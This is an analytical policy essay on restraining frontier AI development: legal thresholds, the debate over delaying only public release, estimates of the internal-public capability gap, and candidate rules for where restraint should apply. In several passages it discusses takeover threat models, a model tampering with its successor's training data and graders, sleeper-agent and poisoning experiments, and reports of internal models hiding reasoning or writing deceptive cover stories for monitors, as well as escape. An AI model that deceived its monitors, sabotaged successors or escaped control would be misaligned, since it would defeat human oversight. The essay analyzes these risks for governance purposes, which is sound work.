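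California's legislature expected its computing power threshold to become outdated. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates each year so that the definition applies to models at the frontier. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A definition based on computing power does fairly well on both counts, but one that required a model to beat every other model would do badly, because the result would depend on competitors' secret work and could change before training ended.

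The table shows where the main duties begin. The EU column follows Pistillo's reading, which no court has confirmed, and the state columns show the duties of large developers.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California | New York, from January 2027 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Research and testing exempt, but risk assessment covers this stage if the model later reaches the market | Safety framework, security for unreleased weights, incident reports | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Participation in federal testing; code, data and weights on request |
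| Internal use | Duties begin when the company puts a system containing the model into service, unless it is solely for scientific research | Review of risks before extensive use; regular summaries of risk assessments | Same as California | No new duty |
| External testing | Probably exempt if the model is not yet in service or on the market | No transparency report if evaluation is the main purpose | Same as California | No exclusion for testers, so the developer may need to meet its obligations first |
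| Enterprise preview or trusted access | Placing on the market, if a customer in the EU gets access | Transparency report | Transparency report | Ban on deployment unless the developer has met its obligations |
| General availability | No new event if EU customers already had access | No new report for an unchanged model | Same as California | The same ban continues |

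## Whether delaying only the public release restrains anything

In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and the US government delayed public access to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, while both developers kept building newer models. Around the end of June, *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's small research blog, argued that such delays may do more harm than good.

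The AI Futures Project is a non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI escapes human control. *AI Futures Research Notes*, an entry in Reletter's directory, lists Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo as the blog's authors. The post is in the first person, and either of them could have written it.

The author tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. The same group favors slowing AI development overall. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Semafor reports that the plan includes a temporary pause of frontier research by the United States and China.

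### The argument and its premises

The author worries mainly that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, will take over, or that a small group of people will use AI to take power. Both outcomes arise through a loop in which a company uses an unreleased model to develop a more capable one, then releases the new model to the public. If the new model aims to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to develop the next model, and the loop repeats.

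Since the catastrophe happens after a public release, that looks like the step to guard. The author thinks it is the wrong one, for four reasons:

1. The AI that does the research determines the goals of the AI it builds.
2. Once a company has an AI that could take over, people will probably fail to keep it from being released.
3. A wide gap between internal and public models leaves society less informed and concentrates power.
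4. Delaying only the public release widens that gap and lets the research continue.

All four are at least partly empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A model that helps build its successor could influence it in several ways. Maheshwari and colleagues mention tampering with the training data it generates, the practice tasks used in training, and the automated graders that score the results. Delaney and Acharya cite two relevant experiments. In one from 2023, as few as 100 corrupted examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. In another from 2024, researchers built "sleeper agents" that passed every safety test but misbehaved on a particular trigger. People planted the flaw on purpose in both experiments, which is different from a model passing on its own goals during ordinary research. "Determines" is also too strong for the models of early 2026, since Anthropic's researchers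 still made the company's main advances themselves. The premise becomes more plausible as AI takes over more of that work.

The author gives four reasons for claiming that release will be too late to intervene. A sufficiently capable AI could pretend to be safe. It could outmaneuver the people who opposed its release. Competition between companies or countries would create pressure to use it. And it could escape, or somebody could steal it and release it anyway.

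Some evidence supports the worry about pretense. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. But OpenAI noticed the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra and canceled the launch despite strong competition, so a developer can still stop a release. A possible reply is that GPT-6.1 Astra was nowhere near able to take over, and that a model capable of doing so would hide its deception better. That may be true, but nobody can test it until such a model exists, and a mistake then would do great harm.

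METR supports a weaker version of the claim on practical grounds. After its pilot with four developers, it concluded that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for finding misalignment than assessing one model at launch.

### What the public loses

The author expects public release to spread power among more people, help society understand what is coming, and provide better tools for safety research and for cooperation between people. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Kokotajlo predicted that if AGI were trained in secret, a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the most powerful systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

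There is some evidence that the public discovers things insiders miss. Buck Shlegeris recalls in *How useful is the information you get* that the reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it.

Mythos Preview, however, is evidence that a developer can inform society a good deal without a launch. Ordinary customers could not use it, but Anthropic published a 244-page system card, and governments and security experts reacted strongly within weeks. Still, readers of a system card cannot check it for themselves, and they depend on the developer to publish it in time. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company's own policy called for a public discussion of some internally deployed models within 30 days, and that Anthropic missed this deadline by announcing Mythos Preview after six weeks of internal use.

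The claim about concentrated power is harder to test. Internal models have given their developers an advantage in research, but nobody has yet used one to seize control of a government. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario to prepare for, in which a company whose AI rapidly improves itself gains enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside notices.

The last premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a developer's best model improves by *r* points a month on some test, and the public gets each model *d* months after staff do. The public is then behind by roughly:

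capability gap = *r* × *d*

If *r* is 2 points a month and *d* is 3 months, the gap is 6 points. Doubling either the delay or the speed of research makes it 12. With a delay, the public gets every model later, but the developer's own models improve as fast as before, unless lost sales leave it with less money for research.

### Estimates of the internal-public gap

Nobody outside the companies knows how wide the gap is. The published estimates measure different things and rest on a few known dates, one chart and several people's guesses.

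The dates give a rough range for the time between internal use and public release. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI, or about seven counting from the end of pre-training. Shlegeris estimates about 10 months for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which came out in September 2024, because Q*, apparently an early form of it, existed by November 2023. Maheshwari and colleagues cite GPT-5's three weeks of outside testing as a sign that the internal period has shortened, but three weeks is a minimum, since OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, the first publicly available model of that class.

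Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that frontier capabilities were typically announced three to nine months after they first appeared. Shlegeris estimated that an outsider would need to see 2.5 months into the future to know as much as an employee of a frontier company, which was close to the median view of the company staff he had asked. His estimate is a poor measure of the gap between internal and public models because it includes knowledge of safety techniques and company politics, which he considers more important than early knowledge of what models can do.

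Of these estimates, only Brinton's, in *If it's not safe for the public*, is based on capability scores. He used a METR chart of Anthropic's public and internal models, which dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. For each day from late February to late September 2026, he compared the best public model with the best internal one. The gap averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Counting the period when Fable was unavailable raised the average to 5.4.

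Those points convert only roughly into months. On Epoch AI's own index, the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models corresponded to four to six months. If the two indexes had similar scales, 5 points would be about two and a half to four months. But the indexes use different benchmarks, and the estimate covers only one company, not the industry.

More recent reports suggest a wider gap but give no figures. Mills' sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One sign was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude.

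Whether the gap keeps growing depends partly on competition. Shlegeris thought rivalry had pushed companies to release models sooner, and expected a company to release later if it got far enough ahead to feel safe from its rivals. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that a launch requires a lot of work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building filters, dealing with lawyers and training the model to make slides. A company in a hurry to build the next model has a reason to skip that work.

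### The case for delay

The best argument for delaying public release is that it keeps a model from people who would misuse it. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's explicit aim with Mythos Preview as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had similar abilities. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the company feared that wide access to a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws on its own would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

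Such a delay is useful only if attackers cannot soon get an equivalent model elsewhere. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements, not specialized training. Other developers were therefore likely to produce the same skills whether or not they meant to. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so defenders have roughly that long at most, which is enough time to repair many flaws.

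Defenders also need time for users to install a fix, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. When more people have a capable model, more of them can exploit such flaws before everyone has updated.

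A supporter of delay can also argue from caution, because a company can end a delay whenever it likes but can't undo an attack. If it is unsure how dangerous a model is, waiting a few months may let it find out without giving up much.

The AI Futures author accepts part of this case, and thinks delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has unclear effects over the following one to five years, and is probably bad after that. Wider access lets more defenders prepare, and gradual releases show society what each new model can do. The author also considers the risk of a global catastrophe from Mythos-level models "quite low". But no measurements support that judgment, and much smaller harms could justify a delay. Attackers with Mythos Preview could presumably have found many of the flaws that Glasswing partners found.

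The balance may also differ between subjects. The paper suggests that biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving many defenders of help. If so, good filters could provide much of the protection of a delay in biology. They would work less well in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing.

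The post also outlines a consistent policy of delay, in which a developer would never advance the public frontier and would keep its internal lead large to give defenders the greatest possible advantage. This is close to the rule Gwern Branwen remembered hearing from Dario Amodei in 2022, though for a different reason. The author objects that the policy would take great discipline and cost a lot of money, and that society could be unprepared for a sudden jump in public models later.

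According to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some want to go further than a delay by keeping those models inside the companies and selling products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Others want to stop training new models altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so the company accepts at least part of the argument against relying on delayed release.

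The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for a late pause on different grounds. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and asks what timing would be best for people already alive. Under many of his assumptions, they do best if developers move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. His reasoning doesn't necessarily support a pause that only withholds the AGI from the public. If staff used the AGI during such a pause to build a more powerful system, the danger would grow.

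The arguments for and against delay are therefore partly about different dangers. Delaying a model's public release can protect people from criminals who would use it next month, while doing nothing about a flaw the model is introducing into its successor.

### Rivals, partners and earlier restraint

Public release can speed up research at other companies, because they can use the model in their work or distill it. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, since it would bring dangerous AI closer and shrink the lead that the top company might otherwise use to work on safety. The large distillation campaigns of 2026 show that the effect is real, but not how many months it saved. Delaying public release therefore slows the companies behind the leader.

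The author guesses that the benefits of release are still greater, and notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but by 2025 he believed they would race about as hard as they could anyway. If he is right, secrecy does less to prevent a race, but rivals would still gain from using the model itself.

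A company could instead give access to selected outsiders. The author thinks this misses most of the benefits of a full release, because only a full release shows what a model can do and makes the wider public pay attention. How much limited access helps depends on who the outsiders are. Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview only for security work, which did little for people studying its alignment. In his 2025 post, Kokotajlo proposed giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He also wanted public test scores and a written case for why the models were safe, but he did not want terrorists to obtain the weights.

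Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a similar proposal but does not call for Mythos to become widely available. The proposal includes independent audits, mandatory disclosure of performance data, and funded access for academics and civil society. These measures could reduce the secrecy that worries the AI Futures author while keeping the model from most criminals. They would do less to spread power, because the developer would still decide who could use the model for ordinary work.

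Delaying a launch might also lead to restraint at earlier stages. The author considers this "very possible", but wants people who support a delay for that reason to admit it. There are a few signs of this. The June export controls barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which may have slowed internal use as well. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. But neither case shows that a delayed launch caused a company to slow its research.

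The author's list of policies that might widen the gap is too broad. It includes California's SB 53, which imposes no waiting period and also covers risks from internal use. The author also worries that making developers liable for harm would delay launches without affecting internal use, which the author says does no direct harm. But the breach of Hugging Face during an OpenAI test shows that internal use can do direct harm. A liability law that covered such incidents would give companies a reason to be careful before launch as well.

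### Releasing a model before using it for research

In a footnote, the author makes the stronger proposal that when a model is nearly or fully able to automate AI research, the company should release it to the public before using it for that research. This reverses the usual order, in which staff use a model first.

One objection is that internal use helps a company learn whether its model is trustworthy. The author partly accepts this, but would prefer that a company learn it from uses with lower stakes than AI research. The author adds that a model too dangerous to use either inside or outside the company may be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

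In November 2026, Brinton proposed a simple version of the rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their research. He thought it would not slow AI enough by itself, but would be clear, preserve the companies' revenue and let the United States stay ahead of China.

Dwarkesh Patel added a waiting period in December, in response to an essay by Amodei. Amodei had suggested a law that would stop companies, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a newly trained model to develop a better one. Patel wants the model to be in public use for at least 90 days before its developer uses it this way. He would give companies time to build safeguards before launch, and would allow the public version to refuse requests for help with frontier AI research.

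The proposals have quite different effects. Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0, could have it ready for research on day 10, and needs until day 60 to prepare safeguards for the public:

| Policy | Earliest use for AI research | Earliest public access |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | Day 10 | Day 60 |
| 90-day delay to public release only | Day 10 | Day 150 |
| Amodei's waiting period, at 90 days | Day 90 | Day 60 |
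| Brinton's rule | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Patel's rule | Day 150 | Day 60 |

If only the public release is delayed, research feedback still starts on day 10. The other three policies delay that feedback without making the public wait any longer.

Patel argues that a company which cannot make a model safe for the public certainly cannot trust it to build its successor. He claims that the problems of public use are a subset of the problems of research use. This is partly right, since a company that can't detect a model's misbehavior has trouble with both uses. But some problems arise only with the public. A stranger could trick a model that faithfully follows instructions into helping design a weapon, while a small, vetted research team might use the same model without incident. Patel's rule would make that team wait until the company could prevent misuse by the public, even though the team doesn't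 have that problem.

His rule would also change a company's incentives. If the safeguards took until day 120 instead of day 60, research could not begin until day 210. The company would have good reason to assign more people to safeguards, which is an advantage, but also to launch before the safeguards were ready, so somebody would have to check them.

The public might also learn less from those 90 days than Patel hopes. Under his proposal, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable, the version with stricter safeguards, had been public for long enough. If Fable refused to do frontier AI research, millions of people could use it without seeing how the model behaved when doing the work that makes its internal use dangerous.

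## Whether any rule of restraint draws a principled line

A 90-day wait before research use, a cap on the number of partners and a ban on leading the public market would each restrain a developer at a different stage. The exact cutoff in each rule looks arbitrary. It is hard to say why research use should be allowed on day 90 but not on day 89, or why a company may have 50 partners but not 51. Speed limits have the same weakness, but few people think they should be abolished because of it.

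### What makes a line principled

A rule of restraint draws a principled line if it meets four tests:

- It tracks the reason for restraint, so that the harm its authors want to prevent begins, or becomes much more likely, near the line.
- Outsiders can check whether a company has crossed it.
- It is hard to evade, for example by calling a customer a tester.
- It treats like cases alike.

A ban on Friday launches would be easy to check, hard to evade and the same for everyone, but it would have nothing to do with any reason for restraint. A ban on "anything that makes a catastrophe more likely" would have an excellent reason behind it, but nobody could check compliance.

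Whether two cases should be treated alike depends on the reason for restraint. Suppose one company gives a model to 500 of its own engineers, and another gives an equally capable model to 500 engineers at a partner. Someone worried about research feedback should ask what the engineers are building, while someone worried about theft should ask how well each company protects its computers. Many rules depend on who employs the engineers, but that matters little to either concern.

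The hardest conflict is between matching a rule to the reason for restraint and making it easy to check. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* traces lawmakers' emphasis on launches to product regulation, which assumes that companies finish developing a product before anyone uses it and that the danger comes from use outside the company. Launches are also much easier for outsiders to observe than internal use. But the paper describes internal use as "upstream" of public products because it shapes what the public gets later and when. A rule that applies only at launch may therefore take effect after much of what it was meant to prevent has already happened.

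### Access lists that grow by one user at a time

A gradually growing access program is an example of the sorites paradox, a puzzle usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides and named after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step often enough leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either.

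A company that had promised not to make a model generally available could argue in the same way:

1. A model that one outside organization can use is not generally available.
2. If a model that *n* organizations can use is not generally available, neither is a model that *n* + 1 organizations can use.
3. Therefore, a model that a million organizations can use is not generally available.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument: the cases form an ordered series, neighboring cases differ only slightly, and the description is true at one end and false at the other. Access programs meet all three. In the version philosophers call the forced march, someone asks a company's spokesperson after each new admission whether the model has launched, and the spokesperson can say "no" every time without ever giving an obviously wrong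 answer.

The argument works equally well in reverse. A model that anyone can use is still generally available after the developer bans one fraudulent account. If banning one more account never makes a difference, the model is still generally available when only one user is left. The same reasoning therefore leads to opposite conclusions, which is a good sign that something is wrong with it. Mount Everest has no exact edge, but its summit is on the mountain and the valley floor is not. Similarly, we can be much surer that giving access to one partner differs from giving it to a million than that no single addition ever matters.

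Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Timothy Williamson defends the epistemic theory, which holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, one particular customer did turn the program into a public launch, but we cannot know which. A company that wanted to be certain of keeping its promise would have to stop well short of the doubtful cases, because in those cases it could be right only by luck. Delia Graff Fara's version of the theory adds that the boundary moves with the speaker's interests, so it is never at the step the speaker is considering. This may be why, to someone approving a long series of small expansions, none of them seems to cross the line.

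Supervaluationists instead attribute vagueness to indecision. Nobody has settled exactly what "generally available" means, so there are many acceptable ways to make it precise, such as 20,000 organizations, 100,000, or sign-up without vetting. A statement is true if it holds on every acceptable version, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither. It is true that a model with one partner is not generally available. If a program had 50,000 vetted members, there might be no fact of the matter about whether its model was generally available. Every version has a boundary, but no number is the boundary on all of them.

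This account is more useful to someone writing a rule because it leaves them free to set the limit, which nobody has done. They could set it at 20,000 organizations without misrepresenting what the words mean, but not at two. The exact number is arbitrary within the range that the meaning allows.

Small steps can also add up to a large difference in risk. Suppose that each organization with access independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it to a criminal. With *n* organizations, the chance of at least one leak is:

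chance of a leak = 1 − 0.999^*n*

The overall risk is about 5% for 50 organizations, 18% for 200 and over 99% for 5,000. No single admission adds more than a tenth of a percentage point. If people accept a 5% risk, the limit is 51 organizations. The 52nd would be no more careless than the others, but there is a good reason for the rule to set a limit near that number. A better estimate of the risk from each member would change the limit.

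Some steps in a growing program change what kind of program it is. This happens when the first outsider uses the model for their own work, and again when anyone can sign up without vetting. Counting users misses both changes, because each might add only one person.

### Arbitrary lines as points of coordination

The economist Thomas Schelling found that people who cannot talk freely often reach agreement by settling on whatever option stands out, which is now called a focal point. It need not be fair or even especially sensible, as long as each person expects the others to choose it.

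Schelling asked how enemies keep a war limited. One of his examples was poison gas, which the two sides largely avoided in the Second World War. Enemies can both understand a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, but a rule of "some gas" would require them to settle how much, where and against whom, and they are unlikely to reach the same answers separately. He made a similar argument about small nuclear weapons, which can do the same kind of damage as ordinary artillery. The line between nuclear and other weapons depended on a shared expectation that armies would respect it, and he warned that a single use might destroy that expectation.

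Schelling also suggested an experiment in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if all their limits match. He predicted that simple limits that differ in kind from the alternatives would do best. If AI developers played the same game with limits on access to their models, "nobody outside the company" and "no public sign-up" would be strong candidates, while "no more than 137 organizations" would almost certainly lose. Schelling thought success in the game was relevant to which limits people could settle on, but didn't prove that a limit would last.

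An arbitrary line can therefore be justified if people benefit from sharing a line and no other place for it is clearly better. This argument is strongest when several developers would each slow down if the others did, but they also have to be able to see whether the others are complying. A ban on using models for AI research is a clear line, but a company that cannot see how its rivals use their models internally will suspect them of cheating. Developers have also been using their own models in research for years, so nobody expects them to abstain.

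A company that restrains itself alone can still benefit from a focal point. A conspicuous line helps employees and critics see when to object, and managers would find it embarrassing to retreat from it. But if the company would gain from crossing the line no matter what others did, the line does not remove that temptation and only makes the crossing easier to notice.

Focal points can also favor one side. A line between employees and outsiders is easy to recognize, but it favors companies large enough to do everything themselves. A small developer might need an outside partner to test a use that a large one could test in another department.

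### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their requirements are decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards usually take more work to use, because each person has to guess what the law requires and an official then has to judge what they did.

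A rule that costs *W* more to create than a standard, but saves *S* each time someone applies it, pays for itself after *W*/*S* uses. For example, if a precise rule costs an extra $10 million to work out and saves $500,000 per decision, it breaks even after 20 decisions. A developer may make that many similar decisions in a week about admitting new partners to an access program. But it launches a new frontier model only a few times a year, and the technology may make the rule obsolete before the twentieth launch. On cost alone, then, a rule is better suited to admissions than to launches.

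People are also more likely to follow a law if they can easily work out how it applies to what they are about to do. One of Anthropic's early investors remembered a promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier with a launch. Such a promise is a standard with no court to apply it, and people were still arguing about whether Claude 3 met it after the model was on sale.

A rule can forbid harmless acts and allow harmful ones, because its drafters have to choose the boundary before they see the cases. A cap of 51 partners would exclude a careful hospital that applied late and admit a careless software company that applied early. An official applying a standard could distinguish between them, given enough time and information.

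Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple or very elaborate, and a standard can lead to a crude judgment or a careful one. A schedule of graded duties with ten thresholds is therefore still a rule if all ten are published in advance, though people sometimes mistake graded duties for vague ones.

The same choice arises for AI regulation in general. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mainly with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee compliance, and adding specific rules over time. They worry that detailed rules would quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Their advice depends on several assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, that developers' incentives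 do not match the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

That division of labor is plausible for public launches. It is much less plausible for internal use, because a regulator that receives only a summary cannot oversee anything closely. If a company must use its models "responsibly" and only it can see how it uses them, the company writes the standard, applies it and judges the result. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if their assumptions fail, and also recommend urgently building regulators' capacity.

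### Seven candidate rules

An exact rule needs a fixed point of comparison. Let *L* be the best publicly available model's score, on tests named in advance, on the day the rule takes effect. A "covered model" is any model that scores above *L*. Unlike *L*, *P*(*t*), which is still the best score among other developers' public models at time *t*, can rise with every launch.

1. **No training beyond the frontier.** A developer may not train a model to a score above *L*.
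2. **No internal research use.** A developer may train a covered model and test its safety, but may not use it for work that materially helps to build another model.
3. **No outside access.** Nobody outside the developer may use a covered model or receive its weights.
4. **No access except for evaluation.** Outsiders may use a covered model only to evaluate it, and must give up both the model and any right to exploit its outputs when they finish.
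5. **No general availability.** Selected outsiders may use a covered model for their own work, but the developer may not offer it to the public or to ordinary customers.
6. **No launch above the best public model.** A developer may make a model with score *c* generally available only if *c* ≤ *P*(*t*).
7. **Duties that rise with measured effects.** No stage is off limits in itself. Duties depend on how much a model speeds up research, what outsiders can newly do with it and how much harm a thief could cause. For research, for example, a developer might have to file a report if a model speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1, pay for an outside audit at 1.5, and stop using the model for research at 2.

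The numbers in the graded rule are only examples. The ban on research use resembles Brinton's proposal, except that he would lift the ban once the public could use the model.

The table applies all seven rules to the same cases. It assumes that the model scores above both *L* and *P*(*t*) on general tests, and that staff use it for research in the last two rows only.

| Case | No training | No research use | No outside access | Evaluation only | No general availability | No launch above *P*(*t*) | Graded duties |
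|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty testers under confidentiality | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows | Few, mainly security |
| An agency that tests a model and then uses it | Forbids | Allows, unless the agency helps to build AI | Forbids | Forbids once use begins | Allows | Allows | More once use begins |
| Fifty paying partners | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Depend on what partners gain |
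| A public version with safeguards | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Depend on how well safeguards work |
| Published results from an unreleased model | Forbids | Allows, unless the results help to build AI | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Few, unless the rule counts effects on rivals |
| A shelved model that staff still use for research | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Depend on the research speed-up |
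| 5,000 staff use a model for research, and partners have 500 users | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, because of the partners | Forbids, because of the partners | Allows | Allows | Depend mostly on the staff's research |

### How the early rules fare

Only the ban on training forbids every case in the table, because it prevents the model from existing. It directly prevents an advance in the existence sense, and also prevents the other kinds of advance that would have followed from the model. It is the bluntest of the seven rules because it forbids a model that would have produced a mathematical proof and then stayed on a guarded server, as well as one that would have built a dangerous successor.

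The ban is also less exact than it looks, because a developer learns a model's score only by testing it, sometimes after the model has already passed *L*. The developer can also raise the score after training by giving the model better tools or more time to work, so the rule would have to cover those improvements. A limit that rose on a schedule, instead of a permanent *L*, would slow development without freezing it. Such a limit would fit the AI Futures Project's July proposal, since Axios reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether.

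For research feedback, the ban on research use is much better targeted. It is the only rule that allows the model to exist but forbids both cases in which staff use it to build another one. It also handles the shelved model correctly, which no rule about outside access does. The ban doesn't depend on the number of partners, which has little to do with how fast the developer's own research goes.

The rule's great weakness is that outsiders can hardly check whether a company follows it. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York has an independent way to verify what companies report. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, partly in public and partly in confidential reports. Records of use would help most, but a company could leave things out of them. Employees could reveal a breach if the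 law protected them. In their January 2026 comparison, Kwon and Casper found such protection in California's law but not in New York's.

A developer could evade the rule even while keeping honest records. It could distill a covered model into a weaker one that scores just below *L*, then use the weaker model for research. It could also have the covered model write a general programming tool that is very useful to AI researchers. A good version of the rule would count making either one as research use if the developer intends to build models with it, but someone would have to prove that intention.

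### How the access rules fare

The ban on outside access is simple, and one user with a screenshot can prove a breach. It limits advances in access and prevents ordinary distillation by rivals. But it works badly for the fifty testers, the people most likely to find out that something is wrong, and it allows use by 5,000 employees while prohibiting use by 500 partners' users. A developer could even end a breach involving some outsiders by buying the company they work for, though the same people would still be doing the same work with the same model.

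A rule that lets outsiders evaluate a model but not otherwise use it fixes the problem with testers. Among the access rules, this one best tracks what people outside the company can newly do, because it distinguishes fifty people who test a model from fifty who profit from it. It also lets a government agency test a model but not use it in the agency's work. As with the NSA analyst, it is hard to notice when testing turns into use, and an exact definition of evaluation does not help with that.

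A ban on general availability is the easiest to check, since a journalist can try to open an account. It limits public access, which makes sense if the main worry is misuse by strangers. The AI Futures Project author, who argues against delaying only public release, accepts that an AI would need greater capabilities to take over from inside a company than after a public launch. The line between internal use and public release therefore marks a real difference in danger, even if a ban at that point comes too late to affect the research that produced the model.

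The ban on general availability allows every kind of partner program, including one with 50,000 members. Defining general availability as sign-up without vetting would make the rule clear, but a developer could vet applicants by asking for little more than a name and an email address. The rule therefore needs a minimum standard of vetting or a cap on members, and either would be partly arbitrary. The ban also stays in force after rivals have launched equally capable models, when keeping one more from the public achieves much less.

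The safeguard filters on Claude Fable 5.1 made it perform almost exactly like an older model on hacking tests, although it was much better at other work. If *L* came only from hacking tests, the rule might not cover the public version. A company that chose the tests would have a lot of influence over whether its own launch broke the rule, which is a reason to have someone else choose them before the model exists.

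### The trouble with waiting for rivals

A ban on launching a model more capable than the best public one solves one problem with the fixed limit, because it lets a developer catch up once others have released stronger models. It addresses competitive pressure and public access, but not research feedback.

Another problem with the rule is that the public frontier would stop advancing if every developer adopted it. Suppose that the two best public models, from different companies, both score 100. Neither company may launch a model that scores 101 until another developer has done so, and no other developer may go first either. A rule meant to let companies keep pace therefore becomes almost the same as a ban on general availability for any model that scores above 100. Companies that follow the rule could launch such a model only after somebody else broke it, so in practice the least careful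 developer would decide when the careful ones could launch.

Allowing a small lead creates the opposite problem. If a lead of up to 5 points is acceptable, one company can launch at 105, the other at 110 and the first at 115. After ten launches, the public frontier has risen by 50 points without anyone breaking the rule. This is the sorites paradox again. A yearly limit on the total rise would prevent it, but that would be a speed limit, and the companies would have to agree on who could use the allowance.

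None of the access rules limits what developers can publish about results from an unreleased model, although rivals can learn from those results. A rule against advancing the frontier of knowledge would need to limit publication, which could deny mathematicians a useful proof and the public an early warning. That is a good argument for accepting this gap.

### How graded duties fare

Graded duties can address all five kinds of advance, and they handle the last row of the table best. Under these duties, it matters that 5,000 people are speeding up AI research while 500 others are doing something else, but the numbers of employees and partners do not matter in themselves. The duties treat the shelved model the same as an equally useful model on sale.

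The outcome then depends on the measurements, which are poor. Anthropic reported only that Claude Mythos Preview had sped up the company's progress by a factor of less than 2. On the illustrative scale of 1.1, 1.5 and 2, that would not settle whether the company had to do nothing, provide a report or undergo an audit. The staff who can best estimate the effect work for the company that would have to pay for the audit. An outside evaluator could repeat some of the measurements, but would need time with the model and the people using it.

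Thresholds also bring back the problem of small differences, because a factor of 1.49 is hardly safer than one of 1.51. The problem is milder when duties rise in several steps, because a small measurement error then usually means one audit too many or too few. With a single threshold between no duties and a complete ban, the same error can move a company from one to the other. This is a good reason to use steps when people cannot measure an effect precisely.

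### The case for one bright line

A single bright line is harder for people under pressure to rationalize crossing. A manager who wants to keep using a model can find reasons to think its effect is 1.4 rather than 1.5, but it is harder to find reasons to think a forbidden model is not running. Exceptions also affect later decisions. After a year of selling to 200 partners, a company has contracts, sales targets and employees that depend on admitting more partners, so the people considering the next expansion will have different interests from those who promised to keep the program small.

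People can act together more easily when they agree on what counts as a breach. Employees then know when to speak up, customers know when to complain, and rivals know whether to keep holding back. Under a graded schedule, each group can dispute whether a breach has occurred. Agreement matters most when several companies restrain themselves on the condition that the others do too, because any of them might treat an ambiguous case as a betrayal.

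Where the line should be drawn still depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to keep powerful tools from criminals, drawing it at general availability, with a serious vetting requirement, is reasonable. If it is to stop AI from speeding up its own development, the line has to come no later than research use. A line at research use is preferable to a ban on training because it leaves researchers free to study a model before anyone relies on it, but it would need inspectors with access to the company's records.

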